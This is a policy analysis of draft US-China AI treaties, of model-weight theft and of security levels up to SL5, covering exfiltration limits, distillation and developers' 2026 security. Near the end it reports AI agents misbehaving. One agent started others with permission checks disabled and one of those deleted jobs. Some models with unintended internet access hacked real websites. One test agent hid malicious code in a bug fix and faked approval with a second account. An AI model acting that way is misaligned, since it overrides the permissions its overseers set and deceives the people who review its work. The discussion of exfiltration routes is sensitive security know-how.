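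The draft is also unclear about who may see the weights that the technical body collects. A developer doing a monitored run must hand over saved copies of the model on request, including the finished version. The technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives that bears on compliance, unfiltered. But another article denies states access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. The drafters would have to decide which rule takes precedence. *If Anyone Builds It* partly avoids this problem because its agency would keep information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation.

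The clearest call for better security is in an appendix by Scher and colleagues on what governments can do today. In one bullet point of a long list of preparations, they recommend more security for current and future AI projects, to prevent third parties such as terrorists or rogue states from getting and misusing the technology. They don't specify a security level, and their examples leave out the attackers that matter most to a treaty between the United States and China, which are those countries' own intelligence services.

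### Would running a stolen model break the treaty?

Suppose an American company trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP before the treaty took effect and kept the weights private, and another member state stole them afterward. That state would face surprisingly few consequences under the articles in Scher and colleagues' draft.

The ban on large training runs does not cover the theft, because the draft defines training as a process that optimises a model's weights, and copying a file does not do that. If the state runs the model on chips with less power than 16 H100s, it needs no monitoring, provided that it does not combine them into a larger cluster, rotate them between sites to avoid inspectors or use them for prohibited training. The draft has no matching condition about prohibited inference.

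The state could also run the model in a declared data centre. Inspectors there would look for prohibited activities, chiefly large training runs. The drafters expect people to keep using chips for existing AI services, so inspectors would expect to find models from before the treaty. The chip rules don't require them to check whether the operator owns the model.

Limited changes to the model would be legal too. Post-training that uses up to 10²² FLOP needs no report, and 16 H100s could do that much in about a week on the drafters' assumptions. That is enough for the fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards. Between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, the state would need approval and would have to show the inspectors its training code and data, which it might not want to do because it would draw attention to the model.

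Some uses of the stolen model would clearly be violations. The state could not use it for banned AI research, because that ban applies whatever tools the researchers have. It also could not deploy a superintelligence "by any means", but that ban is relevant only if the stolen model is a superintelligence. The closest thing to a general ban on theft is the rule in the article on testing that states will not gain access to models they did not train. In context, this rule limits what states can learn from the technical body's tests. The victim might argue for a broader reading, but the narrow one would be easier to defend.

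The victim would have other options. Under the treaty, a state can raise concerns about "ambiguous situations" as well as violations, and the technical body can elaborate the list of dangerous AI activities over time. Outside the treaty, the victim could use its own criminal law and sanctions. But it would have to start a political argument about whether the theft counts, when it might want a quick response and the thief might hold one of the two vetoes.

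The smallest covered clusters might also go unmonitored for some time. Under the proposal, states have 120 days to bring every covered cluster into declared facilities. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues give a slower timetable: clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10, above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. The hypothetical 5-trillion-weight model would need 72 to 80 H100s at 8 bits per weight, so a cluster just large enough for it would fall in the last group. Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so some of the hardware would be difficult to trace from the start.

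The draft treaty restricts withdrawal more than it restricts weight theft. A state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and help the others certify that it will be unable to deploy any system above the treaty's thresholds. This is the closest the draft comes to limiting which models a state can use, rather than which it can train. But it would do this by removing or disabling the state's covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment. The state could keep its weights, and chips below the 16-H100 line would not count as covered clusters.

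### Models that already exist

Scher and colleagues explicitly address published weights. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and had released the weights of many of them. They accept that nobody can stop people from using the released models, but they think it is feasible to stop people from changing them much. This is the purpose of the post-training limit, which is set at 10²³ FLOP, a fortieth of the compute that went into DeepSeek-R1.

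This is a reasonable way to handle models that are already widely available. It also weakens the case for guarding older private models, since a thief gains little by stealing a model no better than a free download. But if a treaty froze development while the best private model was far ahead of published ones, that model would remain worth stealing, and only its owner's security would keep it from other states.

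The drafters also thought that the models of August 2025 were not obviously able to do much to advance superintelligence just by running, which made monitoring easier. They wrote that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, the longer development continued. They accepted that governments would have to control inference as well as training if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone. Their draft concentrates on training, so it relies on a treaty being in place before such a model exists.

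Scher and Thiergart similarly write that if a potentially dangerous model is widely available, inspectors may have to monitor inference, which is much harder. They hope that making a dangerous model will at first require a large training run, which inspectors can detect more easily. A state that steals such a model doesn't need to train one.

### How far does a narrow scope excuse the gap?

A fair defense of these proposals is that they were not about security. Scher and Thiergart chose their example goals to illustrate verification methods, and they describe pre-training compute as a highly imperfect stand-in for risk. Baker and colleagues covered only large-scale compute, partly to keep inspectors away from small clusters and consumer hardware, and they admit that this leaves a gap. A paper on tracking chips does not have to solve every other problem first, and it does not mislead readers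 if it states its scope openly.

One could make a stronger defence of the draft treaties by arguing that the drafters left out weight security because the treaties work without it. The treaties aim to prevent superintelligence, not to control who can use existing AI, and someone who stole a model's weights would still be subject to the limits on training and the ban on research.

That defence is convincing as long as the stolen model cannot do AI research. Scher and colleagues think states can verify the research ban because few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, have the necessary skills. Inspectors can interview them, track where they work and protect those who report violations. A model that could do their work would remove this advantage, because a few officials could run it without recruiting anyone the inspectors know. Any state that had such a model before the treaty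 would pose this risk, and theft would increase the number of such states.

The draft would also allow some new models that could be worth stealing. Its technical body could approve runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. These runs would need oversight, but the draft does not require the resulting models to be stored securely. Some might be too specialised to be of much use to a thief, but a large general model with a medical purpose might still be useful.

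Scher and colleagues want development to resume eventually after the halt, and their possible conditions include "strong misuse and proliferation controls" and a single AI project under global monitoring. Proliferation controls would presumably have to cover that project's weights, which would be extremely valuable. So the drafters see a need for something like weight security, but only at the end of the process. RAND's estimate of five years for SL5 suggests that the work would have to start long before the halt ends.

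Another defence is that developers will protect their own property without a treaty. Scher and Thiergart note that developers may restrict where weights go for ordinary security reasons. Self-interest does provide some protection, but a company pays the whole cost of better security while other countries bear part of the damage from a theft, so the company will tend to spend too little. Self-interest also provides no protection when the developer or its government wants a secret copy.

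### The four texts compared

The table uses "mentions" for a text that brings up protecting weights but doesn't require it. The entries on weights and security levels for *If Anyone Builds It* describe Articles I to XI, which cover training, chips, research, inspections and disputes.

| Text | What it would limit | Stolen or published weights | Security level | Who would enforce it | Treatment of weight security |
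|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Nothing itself; studies three example goals | Keep weights in a few monitored data centres; dangerous public models may require monitoring of inference | OC5 attackers, and insiders from the host state | Outside its scope | Mentions it, and urges early work |
| Baker and colleagues | Nothing itself; studies rules on large-scale AI | Protect weights during verification; general company cybersecurity not necessarily covered | Implies state attackers | Mostly outside its scope; lists options such as sanctions | Mentions it |
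| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³; reports from 10²²; monitoring above 16 H100s | Accepts the use of published models; no article on theft | None in the articles | A coalition led by the United States and China | Mentions it in an appendix; no duty in the articles |
| If Anyone Builds It | The same limits | No duty to protect weights | None | A new international agency and the member states | Silent |

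## Does every proposal need the highest security level?

Neither draft treaty includes a duty to protect weights. Whether that is a serious mistake depends on what the limits on compute are for. Governments might count chips to stop models beyond today's frontier, to limit which states hold frontier models, to monitor every use of a model, to preserve a lead that lets one side slow down, or to keep dangerous models from terrorists. The thief to guard against is not the same for every goal. RAND matched each security level to a class of attacker, so a drafter can work out the level needed by identifying the relevant thief.

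Google already reasons this way in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks. For a model that could help people with few or moderate resources make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the framework recommends "Security Level 2+", meaning SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced outsiders. Google reasons that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be capable of an OC3 theft. States might want a model that greatly assists cyber attacks, but Google recommends 2+ for that too, because automated defences could reduce the harm and stricter security would slow innovation.

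The same method gives these levels for compute-based proposals:

| Goal | Thief to plan for | Level for the weights | Effect of one theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop models beyond today's frontier | A state that wants an existing model | No particular level while existing models are not dangerous in themselves; SL5 once one can automate AI research | The thief gets an existing model but needs a banned training run to go further |
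| Limit which states hold frontier models | The most capable state left out | SL4 or SL5, depending on that state | One more state has the model, probably for good |
| Monitor all use of a model | Any leading state, including the developer's own | SL5, with added protection against the host state | Some use goes unmonitored |
| Preserve a lead | A rival superpower | SL5, and similar protection for research ideas | The lead shrinks or disappears |
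| Keep dangerous models from terrorists | Criminal groups, terrorists and insiders | SL3 | Terrorists may get a model without safeguards |

### When a halt survives a theft

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave existing models in use, so a state that stole one would gain a model that its owner was already allowed to run. To get a better model, the state would still have to do a large training run, which inspectors would be looking for.

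The halt fails if the stolen model is dangerous enough. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who co-wrote the draft treaty, calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, if it can substantially help to develop a model that can, or if someone could modify it to do either. A model that automates AI research is the hardest case for a halt, because it can find more efficient training methods just by running.

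This could matter soon. Suppose a forbidden model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, an equally capable model would fall below the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. In just over six years, it would need only 10²² FLOP, or about a week on 16 unmonitored H100s. At the fastest rate, it would reach these levels in about 7 and 20 months.

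The draft treaty's research ban would do little to stop this, because its inspectors would mainly track human researchers. A state with a stolen research model would probably not match the historical rates of progress, which a whole industry achieved with plenty of chips for experiments. Even so, a halt meant to last decades would fail if such a project continued for long.

A model that can do this therefore needs SL5 against a leading state. Google recommends only SL4 for a model that can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams, and SL3 for one that has already made AI progress substantially faster. Google reasons that the speed-up in the SL3 case will come from models combined with other software and working practices, so the weights alone would be worth less to a thief. It presents these levels as minimums for the whole field. But RAND's SL4 is meant to protect against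 standard state operations, and a state might well make such a model a top priority.

It may also be hard to tell when the higher level becomes necessary. Barnett argues that nobody can reliably measure whether a model is capable enough to set off this kind of progress, so he recommends acting early. A developer that waited for proof before improving its security might already have lost the weights.

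### Goals that depend on who has a copy

If an agreement aims to limit which states hold frontier models, the security level it needs depends on which states it excludes. RAND cites allegations that North Korea spends about $400 million to $800 million of its military budget on cyber operations. That would pay for dozens of OC4 operations at up to $10 million each, but a single OC5 operation could cost more than the entire amount. The US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. SL4 might therefore be enough for an agreement in which the United States and China both keep their models and try to exclude smaller states. An agreement meant to keep a model from either country would need SL5. Budgets are only a rough guide, since skill and existing access also matter.

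The thief can also choose the least secure developer that has a suitable model. Google acknowledges that its recommended security levels will be effective only if the entire frontier field applies them. A state that has the weights can also pass them on. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop further spread from a small group, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made more copies.

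Monitoring all use of a dangerous model is more demanding still, because it has to cover every cluster large enough to run the model. Barnett describes monitoring that either detects forbidden work, such as developing biological weapons, or verifies that chips run only approved models. After a theft, a halt on training can still prevent the development of a better model, but control of use fails once a copy is running on hidden chips.

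The owner can't repair this by deleting the model. Training a frontier model normally involves many copies on different chips and many saved checkpoints, so other states couldn't reliably confirm that all of them were gone. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, and says a developer could extract the weights from secure hardware much more easily than an outsider. Even if surveillance began as soon as governments recognised the danger, someone might already have taken a copy. For this goal, SL5 has to be in place before training begins, along with the protection against the host government that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls for.

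A government might also want to keep a lead over its rivals so that its developers can slow down and work on safety. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that theft of weights could erase years of technological lead and make racing worse. The actual lead may be much shorter. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States were relying on that lead to make time for safety work, a single well-timed theft could eliminate it.

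This goal needs SL5 for the newest models because the thief would be a rival superpower with every reason to make the theft a top priority. Older models matter less. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner dismissed the theft of GPT-4's weights as unimportant compared with the theft of a future model that matches humans in every area. Protecting the weights would still not be enough, because leaked research ideas can also erode a lead, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out.

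Keeping dangerous models from terrorists requires only SL3. RAND puts terrorists in OC3, the class of attackers SL3 is meant to stop, along with hackers and disgruntled employees. Its feasibility scores for OC3 are based on whichever of these groups is best at each kind of attack. Google chose a slightly lower level, 2+, for weapons-related models because it expects the likely users to be less capable than RAND's OC3 scores imply.

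Terrorists could also get a model indirectly, from a state that had stolen it and guarded it badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares the risks of stolen weights with those of published ones, but notes that stolen weights might come without any safeguards. The state would have its own reasons to keep a weapons-capable model away from terrorists. A treaty that relied on SL3 would depend on those reasons being strong enough.

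### The case against superpower-proof security

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls information security against superpowers "implausible" and proposes concentrating on defending against terrorists and insiders. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a commentary on the paper, Dan Hendrycks accepts that SL5 would have benefits but calls it "remarkably daunting" and arguably much less crucial than SL3 or SL4.

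Part of their argument is that strict security would exclude talented researchers and slow down everyone who remained. Many researchers at American AI companies have backgrounds and family in rival countries, and many others would fail to get a security clearance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) supports this point even though it recommends very strict security, with the US national security community running the physical, cyber and personnel security of a joint project with American allies. It warns that such security would probably have severe effects on recruitment, retention and the speed of research.

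Hendrycks and his co-authors also worry about escalation. They want superpowers to restrain each other through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each side threatens to sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance. The sabotage could range from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centres. This deterrence works better if each side can see what the other is doing. A government that could no longer see inside a rival's project might assume the worst and attack it openly.

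The priorities of Hendrycks and his colleagues fit their view of who would misuse AI. Hendrycks told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the risk of biological weapons comes mainly from rogue actors and that superpowers are less interested in them. He and his colleagues also support strict rules on chips, including round-the-clock cameras in data centres, physical inspections and detailed ownership records. But they designed these rules to keep large amounts of compute from terrorists and rogue states, and SL3 or SL4 is a reasonable requirement for that purpose.

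It works less well as a reason to leave SL5 out of a treaty that limits superpowers. Sabotaging a training run does not affect a copy that someone has already stolen. The thief can keep the file on drives in several places and run the model on a handful of servers in an ordinary building. Sabotage might discourage the thief from training a successor, since a rival could still threaten the large data centres this would need, but it would do little to stop the thief from using the stolen model.

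Supporters of mutual sabotage could reply that theft might even be stabilising. If one superpower is about to pull ahead, a rival that steals its model restores the balance without bombing anything. Hendrycks and colleagues list weight theft among the covert actions available to a state. The argument is reasonable if the aim is to stop one country from dominating the others. It doesn't work for a treaty that aims to limit who can use a model, because each theft adds another user.

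Sabotage may also not work against training itself. Readers of Hendrycks's commentary objected that a state could put its AI cluster deep underground and disconnect it from outside networks. One argued that cyber attacks rarely disable anything for more than days or weeks, and that there are dozens of major data centre sites. Another pointed out that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a hidden project was still catching up or about to make a breakthrough. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer the first two objections with physical attacks, but the last objection applies to physical attacks too.

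*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, finds that mutual sabotage requires clear visibility into rival projects and security weak enough to make threats of sabotage credible. The team favours a global halt and rates the risk of war under mutual sabotage as high. Whether or not that rating is right, high security conflicts with mutual sabotage, because the measures that stop spies from copying a model also make it harder for them to watch or disrupt the project. A government that pursues SL5 therefore weakens the covert part of this deterrent.

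The objection about speed depends on developers racing each other. During a verified halt, a developer that can no longer train larger models loses much less by making its researchers work slowly behind strict controls. It would still pay for secure buildings and hardware, and its existing services might become less convenient. But the largest drawback that Hendrycks and colleagues identify, falling behind competitors, would shrink if the competitors had stopped too.

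If no one can achieve SL5, a compute-based treaty couldn't credibly promise to monitor every copy of a model that a superpower badly wanted. It could still try to stop new training before anyone built a dangerous model, and SL3 could still help against terrorists.

### How a long pause changes the odds

Stolen weights stay current for longer during a pause, so a slow operation becomes worthwhile even if it would yield an obsolete model in a race. The attacker would have time to recruit an employee, wait for that person to be promoted and try again after a failure.

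The risk adds up over time. If *p* is the chance of a successful theft in each two-year period, the chance of at least one theft in *n* periods is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A ten-year halt contains five two-year periods. If the chance of theft in each is 10 per cent, the chance of at least one theft over the ten years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If it is 20 per cent, the ten-year chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Over 20 years, the figures would be about 65 and 89 per cent. To keep the ten-year risk at 10 per cent, developers would have to hold the risk in each two-year period to about 2 per cent.

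Nobody knows the value of *p*, since even the definition of SL5 gives no failure rate. Past incidents also provide little evidence for estimating it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but the most capable thieves are the least likely to leave public evidence.

The calculation also assumes that the risk is constant and that each period is independent of the others. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true. Suppose experts estimate *p* at 15 per cent, which gives a ten-year risk of about 56 per cent. If that estimate reflects an even chance that the security is perfect or that it has a 30 per cent chance of failing in each period, the ten-year risk falls to about 42 per cent. Having several developers with similar models would raise the risk. Three of them, each with an independent 10 per cent risk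 in every two-year period, would have a 79 per cent chance of at least one theft in ten years.

Defenders can also use the time to improve. If *p* started at 20 per cent and fell to 5 per cent after four years, the ten-year risk would be about 45 per cent instead of 67. But 36 of those 45 points would come from the first four years, so a government that waited until the day a halt started to begin serious security work would be starting late.

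The risk is much lower if the weights need protection for less time. On the same assumptions, a country that only had to protect a six-month lead would face a 3 to 5 per cent chance of theft in that time. This estimate is probably too low, since a rival that expected to fall behind permanently would concentrate its efforts in those months. How much a government should worry about any of these figures depends on its goal. A halt could still work despite a 67 per cent chance that someone steals a model with no dangerous abilities, but a plan to control all use of a dangerous model could not work with the same chance of theft.

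### Published weights and copied abilities

Even perfect security would not help if another developer published an equally capable model. RAND notes that securing particular copies has no value once the weights are public. Google's framework allows weaker protection when similarly capable models are already available with less security, or when Google judges that the benefits of publishing outweigh the risks. That is sensible for one company, but it means that a treaty to control the use of a model needs a rule on publication as well as on theft. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

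A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without getting its weights. In distillation, a developer collects one model's answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies allege that the companies, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, often using intermediaries that hid who was asking. They say this significantly shortened the companies' development time and reduced their training costs.

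One allegation concerns Kimi K3, the model that AMD ran on a single server. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot AI trained it partly on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. These are accusations by one government against a rival country's companies, but the method they describe, distillation, doesn't require a break-in. RAND included distillation among its 38 attack routes in 2024, when most of its experts said they were very uncertain how feasible such AI-specific attacks were.

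Distillation differs from theft in that the copier still has to train a model, so a compute limit can restrict it. The limit may be too loose to do so, because it counts the FLOP spent on the new model and ignores those spent on the model that supplied the answers. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use. Kimi K3 uses about 103 billion weights at a time, so training it further on 10 billion tokens of a better model's answers would take

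6 × (1.03 × 10¹¹) × 10¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is below the 10²² FLOP reporting threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The result would probably fall short of the original model, and some training methods would need far more compute. Still, a state could improve a published model this way without declaring anything.

The agencies recommend that American companies look for suspicious accounts, share what they find and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. A developer could prevent distillation more reliably by withdrawing its best model from public use, but Scher and colleagues' draft is meant to preserve public access to existing AI services.

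## How close are frontier developers to that level?

According to the latest public evidence, OpenAI and Anthropic are at least two levels below SL5. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that both companies are at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. A company at that level can probably keep out criminals, but not a capable state.

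The amount of press coverage makes the rating look better supported than it is. Reuters could not verify it independently. Articles such as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) repeated it but relied on the same newspaper. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, agreed with the rating on the record, telling the Financial Times that neither company fully meets SL3 and that both are well below the security they would need against China.

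Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessment without access to the company's internal systems. This is a reasonable complaint, because an outside assessor can study only published policies, known incidents and what staff will discuss, and could easily miss a defence that the company keeps quiet. But an outsider could just as easily miss a weakness, so the true level might be lower than RAND estimated. The disagreement makes little difference to a treaty that needs SL5, because Anthropic itself accepts that it can't reliably stop a leading state.

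### The attackers that Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic acknowledged this in a Risk Report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a review on a security blog, summarises the report's appendix on weight security. Anthropic designed its current protections, ASL-3 (a level on its own scale, not RAND's), against cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders are "out of scope", and so are states that use new chains of zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. In such a chain, an attacker might use one flaw to take over an employee's laptop and another to get from there to a server.

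Anthropic added that no frontier developer can stop such attackers. Its statement about itself is better evidence than the Financial Times rating, because Anthropic can see its own systems and has little reason to exaggerate their weaknesses. Its statement about other developers is weaker evidence, because it can't inspect their systems and it looks better if they can't stop these attackers either.

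Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) at one time excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers it aims to stop. Since May 2025 it has excluded any insider who is sophisticated or works for a state. This exclusion may explain why an assessor would put Anthropic just below SL3, since RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal groups.

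Anthropic has not widened the range of attackers it plans for since May 2025, when it introduced ASL-3 alongside Claude Opus 4 and described the security measures as protection against non-state threats. Fifteen months later, it still excluded the most capable states, although its models had become much more valuable to steal.

Anthropic keeps one of those models, "Model 2", for internal use (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). On a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, while Mythos 5, which selected outside organisations can use, scored 50.3 per cent. These scores suggest that the first model to automate AI research may be one that outsiders know little about, though they don't show that Model 2 can do so. A treaty that required strong security only for models on sale would not cover a model kept for internal use.

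Anthropic expects weight security to become harder because it is adding computing capacity from several providers, some with less mature security than others, and it thinks models are improving faster than defences. Its stricter identity checks and its defences against distillation also close off easier ways to get a model's abilities, which gives a determined rival more reason to steal the weights.

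Anthropic lists ten controls that protect the weights, including limits on outbound bandwidth, approval by two people before anyone can access the weights, a rule that only approved programs may run, and hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts. It removed its caveats on six of the ten from the public version and did not identify which six. That makes sense because attackers read these documents too, but it leaves other governments unable to judge the controls for themselves.

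### Break-ins, leaks and spies in 2026

Some of the year's incidents required far fewer resources than a state has. In October, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room (TechSpot, "OpenAI employee arrested", October 2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, and the engineer pleaded not guilty. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) lists the case among those that have drawn Silicon Valley's attention to spying. Anthropic had planned regular sweeps for hidden devices as early as October 2024, as part of its ASL-3 preparations.

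In September, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. A team of three is closer in size to RAND's lower attacker classes than to the hundred people RAND assumes for a standard state operation, though breaking into a company does not necessarily give an attacker access to its model weights.

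The Hacktron researchers also had help from a model, which RAND's 2024 figures for staff and budgets did not account for. A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, suggests how far such help might go. In July the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times, using several models with internet access and the usual safeguards off. ai.rud.is reports that the models acted against real targets in ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. It hid the code in a genuine bug fix and used a second account to make it look as if someone else had approved the change.

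The agent had picked the wrong project, so this was not expert work. But tampering with software that other people rely on is one way into a well-defended company, and planning it used to take skilled staff. If models can do more of that work, a group with the budget of a criminal gang could mount attacks that RAND would have expected only from a state. A company's security could then decline even if it kept every SL3 measure in place.

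In April, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the route the same day and found that nobody had accessed the weights. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic needed an outside tip to discover the problem.

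Two other cases from the Risk Report concern monitoring and network isolation, which are both central to SL5:

- An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others with their permission checks switched off, and no automated monitoring covered any of them. Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs.
- In one set of evaluations, models had internet access that Anthropic had not intended. This happened 141,006 times, by thezvi's account, and included three cases in which a model hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed old records after problems at OpenAI.

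Neither case involved a thief, but a spy who took over an unmonitored agent might have stayed hidden longer, because they would try not to delete anything.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts no confirmed thefts of weights, and the companies' statements above add none. This is only weak evidence that the weights are safe, because Anthropic noticed several of these problems only through outside help or luck, even though the people involved were not professional spies trying to stay hidden.

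### Other developers

The ratings reported in December cover only two companies. In *Closing the AI Security Gap*, attacksurfaceai puts frontier AI companies in general at roughly SL3, but a general estimate is a poor guide to any one of them. Google's recommended security levels describe what it thinks the field needs, which may differ from the security now in place. Constantin reports that Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and that even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. This limits casual access but doesn't show how well the servers would withstand an attack by a state.

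Each Chinese model needs a separate assessment. Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so nobody needs to steal them. If a Chinese developer keeps a stronger model private, US intelligence agencies have the same reasons to want it as Chinese agencies have to want an American one. A treaty between the two countries would therefore need evidence about developers in both, but most of the public evidence is about two American companies.

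### What SL5 would require

In March 2026, the SL5 task force published a draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which is the most direct guide to what developers would have to build. Its main controls are an isolated network, secure enclaves for the weights, a physical cap on outbound data, protections built into hardware, and staff vetting.

An isolated network has no connection to the internet or to the company's ordinary office systems. This cuts off most remote attacks, but also much of what AI researchers use every day. They can't download a software package when they need one, and an AI agent working on the network can't look anything up online. Data and updates have to come in through a few controlled points, and an attacker could try to get in through any of them.

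An enclave is a closed area that contains the weights and the chips that use them. Each must fit within a single facility, so that unencrypted weights never travel between sites and guards have only one building to protect. Developers now run popular models in many data centres, some of which belong to other companies. Under the draft standard, every site with a copy would need its own enclave.

Hardware protections guard against people who can reach the machines or control their ordinary software. RAND suggested in 2024 that the industry develop devices that hold a model's weights and let users run the model but not read the weights. Banks already use similar devices to protect encryption keys. But a frontier model needs a much larger protected area than a key does, because it fills the memory of many chips that constantly exchange data.

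Developers also need to vet the staff who maintain these protections. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to take vetting more seriously. Constantin reports that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community to watch for internal risks, and that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and installed turnstiles and tented areas in its offices. Anthropic warned investors that people have applied for jobs under false identities, and that states could put pressure on staff after they join. Checks at hiring would not catch this later pressure, for example if a foreign government threatened an employee's family two years after they joined.

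### Why a cap on outbound data works

The cap takes advantage of the size of the weights. A short list of passwords can leave through almost any connection in less than a second, but a file of several terabytes needs a lot of bandwidth or a lot of time. If the file has *S* bits and the connection carries at most *b* bits per second, copying it takes at least

*t* = *S* ÷ *b*

At 8 bits per weight, the hypothetical 5-trillion-weight model is a 5-terabyte file, or 4 × 10¹³ bits. The table compares it with a 1.56-terabyte file, the size of Kimi K3. The last column shows how much text the same connection could carry, assuming about four bytes per token.

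| Cap on outbound data | Time to copy 5 terabytes | Time to copy 1.56 terabytes | Text it could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion bits per second | 67 minutes | 21 minutes | 310 million tokens per second |
| 1 million bits per second | 15 months | 5 months | 31,000 tokens per second |
| 100,000 bits per second | 13 years | 4 years | 3,100 tokens per second |

On the fast data-centre connection in the first row, the theft could be over before anyone looked at an alarm. Under the cap in the second row, a thief using all the bandwidth it allows would have to go unnoticed for more than a year. A thief who used only a tenth of that bandwidth to avoid attention would need more than 12 years.

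The cap on outbound bandwidth has to be physical because an attacker who controls the network's software could raise a software limit. One way to enforce it is to make the only outgoing link a device that can't transmit faster than the cap. Anthropic already lists limits on outbound bandwidth among its ten controls, but it excludes from their scope the attackers best able to get around a software limit.

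A thief can shorten these times by storing the weights at 4 bits each instead of 8, which halves the file, usually with some loss of quality. A thief who breaks into several enclaves can also take a different part of the file from each. With 20 enclaves, each capped at 1 million bits per second, the theft would take about 23 days instead of 15 months. A treaty that capped each site's transfer rate without limiting the number of sites would therefore be much weaker than it looked.

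A long halt would need a tighter cap, because a model that took 15 months to copy would still be near the frontier. A developer would have to limit outbound data to about 127,000 bits per second across all its sites for the 5-terabyte file to take at least ten years to copy. That limit would allow around 4,000 tokens of text per second.

The cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a few hard drives. Addressing that risk requires exit searches, staff vetting, and hardware that never releases the weights in readable form.

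### The cost to training and customers

A cap on outgoing data that works well for a research site could cripple a consumer service. If a popular service produces a trillion tokens a day, at four bytes per token, it sends out 4 terabytes of text. A connection fast enough for that could also send out the whole 5-terabyte model in about 30 hours.

The developer can't solve this just by adding sites, because the total capacity would be the same. It could instead check that what leaves is text from the model. A thief who controlled a server might disguise pieces of the weights as answers, but a separate system could catch this by re-running some of the requests and comparing the results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes a similar prototype, which runs on the company's live service and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. Its purpose is to detect tampering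 with the models' output, but the same check would make it harder to smuggle data out. A thief might still hide a little information in the choice between equally good answers, so the cap would remain necessary.

Training across several sites would be harder still. Chips that train a model together must exchange updates regularly, and a full set of updates can be about as large as the model. Over a link capped at 1 million bits per second, a single 5-terabyte exchange would take 15 months. Developers can compress the updates or send them less often, but this would not reduce the traffic nearly enough. In practice, an SL5 training run would have to fit inside one facility, so the size of that facility would limit the size of the run.

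This would be a serious handicap in a race, but much less of one under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues. Using the earlier figures for DeepSeek-R1, a training run at the treaty's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 30 days on fewer than 1,000 H100s, which would easily fit in one building. Customers would still be worse off, because the treaty lets people keep using existing models.

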